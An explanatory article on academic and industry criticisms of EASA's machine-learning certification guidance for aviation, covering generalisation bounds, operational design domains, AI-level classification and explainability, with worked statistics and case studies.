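# Criticisms and academic assessments of EASA's machine-learning certification guidance

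## What EASA asks of machine-learning applicants

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves civil aircraft, aviation equipment and operations in the European Union. A company seeking approval for a safety-related system has to show EASA that the system is safe enough. Since 2021 EASA has been working out how companies should show this when the system contains machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its main product so far is the Concept paper, a non-binding guidance document that has gone through two issues and a proposed third. The paper sets out numbered objectives for applicants, covering matters from training data quality to the explanations pilots get in the cockpit. In November 2025 EASA published a first draft of regulatory text, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07.

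Much of the dispute concerns a few objectives, which cover generalisation (how well a model performs on data it has never seen), data coverage, the classification of applications, and explainability. Each is meant to replace something that conventional software certification provides with almost no extra work.

### Why the existing software standards fit badly

Aviation engineers give each function on an aircraft a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure may be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The DAL sets how rigorous development must be. DO-178C is the accepted standard for airborne software in Europe and the United States. Under it, developers write requirements, refine them until a programmer can write code from them, trace the code back to the requirements, and test it against them. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code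 that their tests have exercised. Code that no test reaches suggests that a test is missing or that the code performs a function not in the requirements.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes several places where a neural network breaks this chain. (The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.) Nobody writes down what the network should do in each situation, because the intent is implicit in the training examples. Engineers cannot interpret the network's weights, so they cannot trace them to requirements. Coverage loses its meaning because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, and a single test case can score 100%. Developers also train the model on powerful computers, but it later runs on a small avionics computer, and small discrepancies can arise between the two.

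The same authors stress that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs get consistent responses. The difficulty is that the model's logic comes from learnt correlations, which no one specified. EASA (2026) concedes the same in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writing that the behaviour of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

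### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA replaces the missing chain with learning assurance. Issue 02 of the Concept paper defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise sufficiently and be sufficiently robust.

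Learning assurance belongs to one of four building blocks in the framework:

- The trustworthiness analysis comes first. The applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, information security and ethics.
- AI assurance contains learning assurance, along with data recording and the explanations that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need.
- Human factors for AI covers the people who use the system in operation.
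- AI safety risk mitigation deals with whatever risk remains because, as EASA admits, nobody may be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to satisfy every objective.

The conventional development cycle is V-shaped, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. One of the worked cases in Issue 02 is a visual landing guidance system, which uses a camera to find the runway.

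1. The applicant derives requirements for the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the model together with its pre- and post-processing. For the camera, one requirement might be to locate the runway to within so many metres. The applicant also defines the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the constituent has to work, such as distance, light, weather and type of runway.
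2. In data management, the applicant collects and labels images, checks their quality and their match to the ODD, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. In learning process management, the applicant chooses the kind of model, the performance metrics and the training environment. An applicant who wants certification credit for the training environment has to qualify it (Objective LM-03).
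4. The developers train the model and tune it against the validation set.
5. In learning process verification, they measure the trained model on independent data, examine its stability and robustness, and make the case that it will generalise. This is the bottom-to-top stroke of the V that EASA added.
6. The developers convert the trained model into an inference model, the fixed version that runs on the avionics hardware. They have to document every transformation and show that none of them degrades the model's behaviour (LM-06).
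7. They verify the inference model on its target platform and integrate it into the wider system.
8. The applicant reviews the data and learning work independently, then tests the constituent against the requirements from the start of the process.

DO-178C still governs the conventional software around the model and the code that implements the model. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03, EASA now calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot show which requirement produced an output can at least show that the output arose inside the declared conditions. This approach therefore depends heavily on how well the applicant describes those conditions and how thoroughly the data cover them.

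### How the AI level and the DAL select objectives

EASA classifies each application by how it divides authority between human and machine. Issue 02 has three AI levels, and EASA has since added a Level 0. The sub-levels below come from mefby's summary of the proposed Issue 03.

| AI level | EASA's label | Who does what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The system gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
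| 1A | Human augmentation | The system sharpens what a person perceives; the person decides and acts |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The system helps a person choose a decision or action; the person still decides and acts |
| 2A | Cooperation | The system can select and carry out actions towards the user's goal; the user can override it at any moment |
| 2B | Collaboration | Human and system pursue a shared goal with shared awareness of the situation; the user can still override |
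| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded | The system has full authority; a remote human steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Advanced automation, non-supervised | The system decides and acts with no human involved |

The meaning of "human-AI teaming" differs between issues, which matters when reading older critiques. The term covers all of Level 2 in Issue 02 but, according to mefby, only Level 2B in the proposed Issue 03. The exact boundaries between levels are also disputed.

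The AI level determines which objectives apply, and the DAL (or its equivalent in air traffic management) adjusts them further. For example, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's November 2025 EASA slides, marks some ethics objectives as applying from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2. Every applicant does the full trustworthiness analysis, but the depth of the other three building blocks varies.

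EASA also uses the DAL to limit which constituents it will accept. In Issue 02, it says it will initially refuse constituents that contain items at DAL A or B, because experience is limited and means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. (A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that an applicant has met an objective.) For unsupervised learning, where the training data carry no labels, the highest level it will accept is DAL D. Applicants may not give an item inside the constituent a lower level than the function would otherwise require.

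Proposed Issue 03 may relax that caution in one respect. According to mefby, it contains a "net safety benefit" provision that could lower the required assurance level by one if an applicant demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge the claim, and the reduction would never be available where failure could be catastrophic.

### The disputed objectives and their fate in the draft rules

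Objective LM-04 is the most contested. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a call for "quantifiable generalization bounds". A generalisation bound is an upper limit, holding with a stated probability, on a model's error on data it has not seen. For example, an applicant might claim 99% confidence that the error rate in service stays below one in a thousand. Objectives LM-02 and LM-05 concern performance metrics and validation on independent data sets. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues read the verification objectives together as requiring three kinds of evidence: generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and stable and robust behaviour across the entire ODD, including corner cases. It is unclear whether anyone can compute a bound tight enough to be useful. EASA itself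 gives LM-04 as an example of an objective for which methods are immature, at least in unsupervised learning.

DM-08 concerns the verification of data, and readers differ on how much it requires. Bezzecchi and colleagues treat it, together with DM-07, as a duty to define data quality requirements and check the data against them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reads DM-08 and LM-16 much more strictly, as obliging the applicant to show that verification is complete across every dimension of the ODD and that no safety gaps remain, for instance by dividing the parameter space into hypercubes and checking each one. With ten intervals per parameter, four parameters give 10,000 hypercubes and twelve give a trillion. EASA's own position in proposed Issue 03 seems milder. As mefby summarises it, nobody can exhaustively verify a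 learning system, so the aim is to keep uncertainty bounded and manageable.

The applicant assigns the application to an AI level under CL-01, the classification objective. The level determines which other objectives apply.

The EXP family concerns explainability, which EASA defines in Issue 02 as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, at the right level of detail and the right time. EASA distinguishes operational explainability, for pilots or controllers who need information they can use in the moment, from development explainability, for engineers, certifiers and investigators who want detail about the model's inner workings.

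NPA 2025-07 covers all four subjects but replaces the Concept paper's numbered objectives with "detailed specifications" numbered DS.AI. The draft still classifies systems. According to *Navigating the Runway*, by the trade publisher Halldale, EASA told Halldale that the draft classifies them by level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. The draft also keeps at least operational explainability, which *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-regulation site 120magl, places in DS.AI.170, under human-centred design. Neither account describes a counterpart to development explainability.

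EASA's statements to Halldale about data keep the substance of what Bezzecchi and colleagues found in DM-08. Organisations must define the operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it and that the sets are independent of each other. EASA does not mention proving completeness there. It is vaguer still on generalisation, mentioning verification of performance and robustness, uncertain outcomes, and behaviour on data from outside the intended domain, but no quantified bound. It is therefore unclear whether the draft keeps LM-04 unchanged, softens its wording or drops it, which is the question that matters most to LM-04's critics. Waller's slides do show EASA rearranging its ethics objectives, with some marked to stay as they were and others moved, in whole or part, to explainability or human factors.

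If 120magl's summary is accurate, the draft rules would also admit systems of higher criticality than the guidance does. DS.AI.010 would exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, which roughly corresponds to DAL A, while Issue 02 of the guidance also excluded DAL B. EASA told Halldale only that it is "initially limiting the criticality level". The draft also bars learning in operation, so a model can change only through offline retraining and a controlled update.

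### Legal status, and which text the critics read

None of these documents binds an applicant yet. EASA published Issue 01 in December 2021 and Issue 02 on 6 March 2024, and says in Issue 02 that the objectives do not amount to "definitive or detailed guidance". But in its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. An applicant may therefore have to meet LM-04 as a special condition, even though it is now only guidance.

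The NPA is the step towards binding rules. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and it covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months. 120magl gave the deadline as 10 February 2026, but Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that comments closed in March, so EASA presumably extended the period. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had published neither its responses nor a second NPA, which will adapt the general framework to individual domains such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

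On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning over explicit knowledge) and Level 3. EASA took comments until 12 August and describes the issue as the last Concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

Published assessments lag behind these texts. Bezzecchi and colleagues examine Issues 01 and 02 and do not discuss the NPA. The DLR work by Christensen and colleagues appeared in August 2026, nine months after the NPA, but compares its method with the objectives of the Concept paper. The paper on ODD coverage, from April 2026, also takes EASA's demands from the Level 1 and 2 guidance (Issue 02). Objections to the wording of LM-04 or DM-08 therefore concern guidance that EASA is already revising, and they will apply to the future rules only if EASA keeps the same demands.

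## Whether generalisation can be guaranteed

To meet LM-04, applicants must supply a numerical bound on generalisation. Bounds derived from a model's complexity are usually useless for neural networks. Those derived from test data are easy to compute, but they need independent samples, and an enormous number of them when the tolerable failure rate is very low. Both kinds also assume that the data resemble what the system will meet in service, which applicants cannot check with a formula.

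In Issue 02, EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. The applicant chooses a tolerance ε and a probability δ of being wrong, then shows that the gap stays below ε with probability above 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the bound may still be false for up to one in a hundred data sets.

### Bounds from model complexity

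Statistical learning theory offers bounds that need no separate test set. The classic ones use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, including noise, so a low training error proves little. For n training examples and a VC dimension of d, EASA quotes this bound:

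gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

A VC dimension of 100,000 is modest for a neural network. With that dimension, a million training examples and 99% confidence, the formula allows a gap of about 55 percentage points between the error rates in training and in service. If the model gets 2% of its training examples wrong, the applicant can guarantee only that it will get fewer than 57% wrong in service. Shrinking the gap to one percentage point would take about 12 billion examples.

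EASA concedes in the same guidance that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, and it hopes for sharper ones. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) propose a way to get them. They start from a substitute model that already has a tight bound, measure on unlabelled data how much it disagrees with the real network, and combine the two into a bound for the real network. They report tight results, but describe existing bounds for deep learning as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to particular kinds of model.

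Even a tight VC bound would be poorly suited to certification, because it covers every model in the family at once, whereas the authority approves one frozen model.

### Bounds from test data

For the meantime, EASA suggests bounds that do not depend on complexity. The applicant measures the model's error on a large test set that played no part in training, and the size of the network drops out of the calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

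ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, given n independent samples. For 10,000 samples at 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. A model that errs on 2% of the test set therefore has a true error rate below about 3.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

That might be enough for an advisory function. Many aviation functions need far lower failure rates, and Hoeffding's inequality works poorly at those rates because it doesn't account for how rare the failures are. When a test produces no failures, a direct calculation works better. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n failure-free samples would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the applicant needs enough samples to bring that chance below 5%, or roughly 3/p samples.

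| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free samples, 95% confidence | Failure-free samples, 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

A single failure during the one-in-a-million test raises the number of samples needed for 95% confidence from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The last row matters because the usual target for a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane is around one in a billion flight hours, which nobody will reach by testing alone.

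The figures also require a clean test set. EASA warns that reworking a model after a disappointing test may invalidate the set, and the applicant may then have to create another.

LM-04 requires a bound, and LM-14 requires the applicant to verify it on the test set. If the bound was derived from the test set, the two objectives overlap and there is little left to verify. According to Christensen and colleagues, the proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into an a priori objective (S-LM-06) and an a posteriori one (SU-LM-14). They consider theoretical bounds still too loose to satisfy the a priori objective for large networks.

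### Why camera frames are a problem

Independence is probably the easiest of the assumptions behind these numbers to break by accident. A landing camera running at 30 frames per second records 5,400 frames during a three-minute approach, all showing the same runway in the same weather through the same lens. If low sun hides the runway in one frame, it will almost certainly hide it in the next. A test set of 10,000 frames could come from two approaches, which would make the 1.5-point margin meaningless.

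Statisticians can adjust for this if they know how strongly samples within a group are correlated. If the correlation between the errors on any two frames of one approach were only 0.1, the 5,400 frames would carry about as much information as ten independent ones. The applicant would then need around 1,000 approaches to match 10,000 independent samples. Counting each approach as one sample is safer, but the applicant would need 3 million approaches to obtain 3 million samples.

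### From a bound to a safety requirement

In the thesis *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) works out how to use a generalisation bound in a safety assessment of models that predict a quantity. Dalla Corte measures how often the prediction misses by more than a safety threshold, and requires that rate plus the bound to stay under a ceiling. The proposed ceilings are 10% for failures with minor effects, 5% for major, 3% for hazardous and 1% for catastrophic. The allowed probability that the bound is wrong is 1 in 10,000.

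Under Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 samples give a margin of 2.1 percentage points. A model in the "major" category passes if its measured error rate is 2.9% or less. A model in the "catastrophic" category fails even if it makes no errors, because it would need about 46,000 error-free samples to pass. A direct calculation for error-free tests requires only about 920 samples, so whether a model passes can depend more on the choice of calculation than on the model's quality.

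These ceilings, which are per prediction, look very high next to one in a billion per flight hour. The two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the rest of the system would have to provide most of the safety. Dalla Corte accepts this, calls the ceilings ambitious for the current state of the art, and pairs them with monitors, fallback functions and human oversight.

An average can also hide conditions in which the model performs badly. Dalla Corte therefore adds a second ceiling for the worst of these conditions, such as 7.5% in the "major" category. That ceiling includes no generalisation bound, partly because adding enough samples of rare conditions could make the test set unrepresentative. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) likewise argues that aerospace certification needs more than a global error figure. It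 proposes that the model output a set of plausible values to show how uncertain each prediction is.

### Attempts on aviation problems

The most direct test of EASA's objectives is *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, a 2024 study by researchers at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse. They built a neural-network surrogate (a fast stand-in for another model) of the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, the standard mathematical description of the Earth's main magnetic field. They investigated whether such a network could satisfy EASA's requirements.

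This task should be among the easiest uses of machine learning in aviation, because the reference model can compute the field for any position and date it covers. A developer therefore has unlimited data, no labelling errors and full control over sampling. The researchers call the task relatively simple, yet they found several important problems with some of the guidelines, including ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees. They credit EASA with structuring the discipline, but conclude that general recommendations for trustworthy machine learning should be treated with caution. A camera system would face the same problems, as well as correlated frames and doubtful labels.

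The result does not rule out every useful guarantee. On this task, a developer can easily obtain a test-based bound by running the reference model to label 3 million random points. This bound limits how often the surrogate errs, but not how large its worst error can be. EASA also applies all its learning assurance objectives to surrogates and adds two more, which require the applicant to establish the reference model's accuracy (SU-01) and address the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces (SU-02).

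*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* addresses this problem for surrogates where over-estimating the reference model is always safe, by shifting the network's output upwards. This would suit a braking distance but not magnetic heading, where an error in either direction can be unsafe.

Christensen and colleagues check every input, so they don't need to estimate the generalisation gap. Their collision-avoidance networks compress large lookup tables that prescribe an advisory for each encounter between two aircraft. The researchers run the networks on every point in the tables, about 2 million for the horizontal system and 36 million for the vertical one. The networks reproduce 99.65% of the horizontal entries and 97.77% of the vertical ones. A smaller table stores the correct answers for the rest, and the system consults it before using the network. The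 combined system therefore matches every entry in the original table, however inaccurate the network is.

This guarantee is stronger than any statistical one, but it holds only at the grid points. In flight the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point, and the proof does not cover what happens between points. An earlier version of the technique proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Size is another limit. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full operating envelope of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states in each of its parts. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images.

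Formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, falls between testing and exhaustive checking. An April 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace identified it as an efficient way to meet certification objectives, according to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*. A year later, EASA called it promising for robustness but said it seemed limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs about small regions of the input space. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both complete and scalable.

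### EASA's own research

EASA's early research was more optimistic. In March 2020 it published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that EASA describes as specialising in autonomous flight. According to the press text in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, the report's quantitative analyses showed that it is feasible to guarantee the safety of neural networks at the appropriate levels of criticality. Daedalean's head of machine learning, David Haber, said full certification needed more work. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, covered topics the first had left out.

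Daedalean had a commercial interest in a positive answer, but the optimism conflicts less with the ANITI findings than it seems to. CoDANN outlined how to set failure tolerances and dataset sizes for a given safety level, which is close to the arithmetic above. EASA also cites CoDANN when it concedes that complexity bounds are often too large. The report supports the view that a safety argument combining several kinds of evidence is feasible, but it gives applicants little reason to expect a tight theoretical bound.

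EASA then funded MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), which ran from 2022 to 2024. According to EASA's project slides, it aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for the main learning assurance objectives. The project chose three cases for evaluating methods and tools: transcribing air traffic control speech, drone collision avoidance, and inspecting aircraft from images during maintenance. It also examined data preparation, robustness and the stability of performance.

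EASA wrote in Issue 02 that the means of compliance for LM-04, for robustness (LM-13) and for checking the bound (LM-14) should all benefit from the MLEAP project's results. But EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* appeared in May 2024, two months after Issue 02. The project evidently did not solve the theoretical problem, since Christensen and colleagues still described the bounds as too loose for large networks in August 2026. MLEAP's collision-avoidance case also drew criticism on a more basic matter, the definition of the ODD.

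### Whether the test data represent the operation

A mathematically correct bound can still mislead, because it applies only to the mix of conditions in the test set. Suppose a landing camera errs in 0.1% of ordinary frames and 10% of frames with low sun. If low sun makes up 1% of the test set, the measured error rate is about 0.2%. At a runway that faces the evening sun, low sun might appear in 20% of frames, which would raise the error rate to about 2.1%. That increase exceeds the 1.5-point margin, even if the test set contains 10,000 independent samples.

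The applicant therefore has to define the operational design domain (ODD) correctly before any generalisation bound is of much use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this, because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the concepts involved. The developer describes the intended operation and its users, lists the conditions the whole system must handle, breaks the system into functions, and derives the ODD for each learned part. The developer then records every attribute in a table, with its range, its statistical distribution and the sensor that supplies it.

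They applied the method to PYCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance system, and judged that it fully met eight of the eleven requirements they had drawn from EASA's objectives and partially met the other three. By their count, their ODD for the horizontal system has 16 attributes, while MLEAP's has six, which cover only distance, angles, speeds and time. MLEAP's ODD does not specify the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the data unnoticed. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advisory.

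The comparison is fair, but Werner and colleagues fault MLEAP for omitting distributions, which EASA requires, when their own tables give a distribution only for attributes with a single fixed value. They explain that the others depend on data that nobody has collected yet. That is reasonable at an early stage, but if a developer then derives the distributions from the collected data, comparing the data with the ODD cannot reveal that both differ from real traffic. The case study also assumes perfect GPS and pilots who react instantly, and the table format cannot express conditions that depend on each other or change over time.

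Some of the difficulty comes from EASA's text. Werner and colleagues could not tell whether the system-level operational domain should follow existing aviation practice alone or also borrow from other industries, such as automotive. They also could not tell whether a developer may derive the ODD from collected data or only from requirements, so they had to choose an interpretation in both cases.

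As they describe it, EASA expects subject-matter experts to check that an ODD is complete. That may well be the best method available, but it means that even a bound quoted to several decimal places depends on whether the experts thought to include, for example, helicopters. Dividing the ODD into hypercubes and testing each one would not reveal a missing attribute, because the hypercubes cover only the attributes that were listed.

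### Whether ordinary software faces a lower bar

One objection to LM-04 is that it holds learned models to a standard that other software does not have to meet. DO-178C does not require applicants to estimate the probability that a program will fail. Engineers treat a software fault as a design error to be found and corrected during development. Even meeting DAL A does not imply that code will fail less than once in a billion hours. Dalla Corte explains that, for learned models, EASA's anticipated means of compliance have applicants estimate a failure probability from performance metrics and add the generalisation bound as a margin.

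The objection is right that neural networks differ from conventional software, but it overstates the unfairness. In principle, correct conventional software meets its requirements on every input, while a network with 98% accuracy is wrong on 2% of inputs even if its developers made no mistakes. The network's errors are a performance characteristic, like those of a sensor, and aviation has long set statistical requirements for sensor errors.

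Autoland, which lands an aircraft automatically, is a better comparison than ordinary code. In autoland approval, 46 failure-free approaches support a success rate of only about 95% at 90% confidence, because a system with that success rate would have slightly less than a 10% chance of completing all 46. Those flights provide almost no evidence about one-in-a-million events. Regulators still approve autoland because the flights are a small part of the case. Applicants also simulate huge numbers of landings in varied winds, use the flights to check the simulator, and analyse equipment failures separately. An unsuccessful approach normally ends in a go-around, so the 95% mostly measures how often the system completes a landing and is a much weaker guide to how often it endangers the aircraft.

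A learned landing system could use the same approach, with limited flight data supporting a much larger simulation. The simulator would have to reproduce glare, rain on the lens and worn runway markings as credibly as today's simulators reproduce wind and aircraft dynamics, which would be difficult. But EASA's request for this kind of statistical evidence seems reasonable. The a priori bound is harder to defend, since nobody asks an autoland applicant to derive the landing error from the complexity of the control law.

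## Where the AI levels and explainability objectives apply

EASA's AI levels suit systems that advise a pilot or share work with one, but they are hard to apply to a small network embedded in an aircraft's electronics, which may have no obvious user. Some of the explainability objectives concern crews and others concern engineers, so an applicant who treats them as one group may set aside objectives that still apply.

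### A light detector at the top of the scale

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied Issue 02 to ADIMA, a system from the University of Stuttgart that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's computers without any extra hardware. LEDs of different colours need different voltages to carry the same current, so each colour has its own curve. When the computers start up, ADIMA passes a series of currents through whatever is connected to each port and records the voltages. Two small neural networks process the result:

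- An autoencoder compresses the curve and reconstructs it. Its training data contained only working LEDs of the expected type, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the light is worn or broken, or that the device is not an LED at all.
- If the error is acceptable, a classifier labels the light as red, green, blue or yellow.

Conventional software then assigns each light a function that suits its colour and condition, without human approval, and reports worn or faulty lights for maintenance.

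The researchers consider two uses of ADIMA. In cabin lighting, it checks that the manufacturer has installed the right LEDs. A wrong colour there is a minor inconvenience, and this version has DAL D. The emergency lighting version has DAL A. The researchers rate a complete failure to detect the emergency lights as hazardous, and mistaking another device for an LED as catastrophic because it could start a fire.

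Under CL-01 they classed ADIMA as Level 3B "because the system is hidden from all potential crew", adding that its impact is limited. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so this classification put even the cabin version outside the guidance. They worked through the objectives anyway, but concluded that applicants cannot fully apply them to such a small system. They were also unsure whether the AI levels suit this type of function.

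Cabin lights do seem out of place at Level 3B, where a fully autonomous airliner would also belong. In its roadmap, EASA once considered such an airliner possible by 2035, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*.

One reply is that AI level and criticality are separate scales. The AI level describes who decides, and the DAL reflects how serious the consequences are if the decision is wrong. For example, a thermostat has complete authority over the heating, but nobody considers it dangerous for that reason. On this view, a system can reasonably be both 3B and DAL D.

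This justifies the scale, but not the way Issue 02 uses it. If the AI level only adjusted the objectives, a low DAL could offset a high AI level. But Issue 02 has no objectives for Level 3, so classifying the cabin lights at that level excludes them, however little harm they could do. EASA would initially refuse the emergency version at any AI level because of its DAL, so the complaint about minor functions applies only to the cabin version.

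### Whether 3B was the right reading

EASA tells applicants to identify the high-level tasks that end users perform with a system, under Objective CO-02, and to classify the system by those tasks. It warns that splitting the system into smaller functions may produce too high a level, because of "functions that the end user is not supposed to oversee". Identifying an LED at start-up seems to be such a function. Luettig and colleagues list CO-02 among the objectives they did not cover, and based their classification on the absence of crew.

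Starting the classification from the users gives a different result. For a maintenance technician who receives its reports on worn lights, ADIMA gathers and analyses information, which is Level 1A. The assignment of lights is harder to classify, because ADIMA decides on it and carries it out without supervision.

When classifying an AI-based subsystem, EASA excludes tasks that belong to other subsystems without machine learning, and ADIMA's assignment software is conventional C code. If the applicant draws the subsystem's boundary around the two networks alone, analysis is the only task left to classify. If the boundary includes the assignment software, its unsupervised decisions also count towards the classification, and the subsystem is Level 3B because EASA uses the highest level that applies. EASA also tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

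Level 3B is therefore defensible, but 1A is at least as good a reading, and CL-01 calls for more justification than the one sentence the researchers give. A stronger criticism of the scale is that the same two networks can be classified near the bottom or at the top, depending on where the applicant draws the system boundary on the architecture diagram.

The level is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to assure. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents HaGen, which uses a large language model to suggest hazards to safety analysts. Its developers class it as Level 1A because experts review every output before it enters any certification-relevant document. ADIMA's networks are at the other end of the scale, even though they are small enough to fit in a one-megabyte memory partition.

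### Whether proposed Issue 03 settles such cases

Under proposed Issue 03, either Level 0 or Level 1 might suit ADIMA, but neither fits exactly. The crew never interacts with ADIMA directly, but its output determines which light does which job, and EASA does not allow a Level 0 system to have any link to decisions. Its maintenance reports also reach a technician, which might be enough to make it Level 1. Level 0 would better suit a network that only recorded voltage trends in the background.

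The alternative is Level 3, which EASA adds in the proposed issue and which would bring 3B systems within the guidance. But the oversight ideas that mefby reports for this level seem designed for much larger systems. One is delegated oversight, where an independent system emulates a human supervisor. That makes sense for an aircraft without a pilot but would be excessive for cabin lights at DAL D.

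The draft rules in NPA 2025-07 cover only Levels 1 and 2, so a developer who chose 3B would still be outside them.

### Advice that a pilot always accepts

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is meant to separate decision support from automatic decisions and actions, but Issue 02 defines it inconsistently. In the overview, EASA writes that the user implements all actions at Level 1. In the detailed rules, it writes that a Level 1 system may implement actions automatically and that this does not affect the classification, but then assigns automatic implementation to Level 2A, even when the user has made the decision. EASA's examples of Level 1B include a system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm. If the system then tunes the radio itself, an applicant could find support for either level.

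Even with clearer wording, two systems could fall into different levels when the aircraft would probably fly the same path with either. Suppose a system recommends a runway after an engine failure, and the pilot has five seconds to accept or reject the advice. The system is Level 1B, and the pilot has full authority. In 200 simulator runs, pilots accept every time. If a "cancel" button replaces the "accept" button, so that the system acts after five seconds unless the pilot objects, the system becomes at least Level 2A. But pilots who never rejected the advice would probably never cancel it either, and the aircraft would fly the same path in all 200 runs.

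The choice of button can determine which parts of EASA's guidance apply to the applicant. At Level 1B, EASA proposes an initial set of design principles for explanations. Its new objectives on human-AI teaming start at Level 2A, so an applicant could avoid them by adding a confirmation step that has no effect in practice.

Classifying by formal authority is still reasonable, because applicants need to know the level before they have simulator data and the pilot remains accountable for the flight. Perfect acceptance also doesn't prove that pilots have stopped thinking, since the advice may have been right all 200 times. A better test would include deliberately bad advice. If pilots accept it as readily as good advice, they have little authority in practice, and the applicant should have to meet the Level 2A human-factors objectives. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that people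 may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

An existing prototype resembles the version with the cancel button. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes HAIKU, an EU research project on AI assistants for pilots and controllers. One assistant, ISA, suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. If the controller does nothing for a short period, ISA implements the suggested order. The project classes ISA as Level 2A.

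### Where cooperation becomes collaboration

ISA also shows why the boundary with Level 2B is difficult to apply. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. ISA has some of that ability whenever the controller stays silent, which points towards Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority. But EASA also expects a 2B system to share awareness of the situation with the user, communicate, and redistribute tasks in real time, and a runway-sequencing tool need not do all of that.

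COMBI, another HAIKU assistant, finds up to three airports within reach when bad weather closes both the destination and the planned alternate. It takes less than a minute, while a crew takes 12 to 15 minutes. The pilots can question the suggestions and then choose. The HAIKU work classes COMBI as "2A/2B" because it allows a degree of negotiation. Under Issue 02, however, a system that offers a few options and leaves the choice to the user is Level 1B. Unless COMBI also carries out the diversion, the HAIKU classification is based on how it communicates rather than on what it has authority to do.

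EASA's Level 2B thus combines negotiation with the authority to act, although COMBI can negotiate without any authority and ISA can act without negotiating. It would be more informative to record what a system may do without approval and to describe its communication with the user separately.

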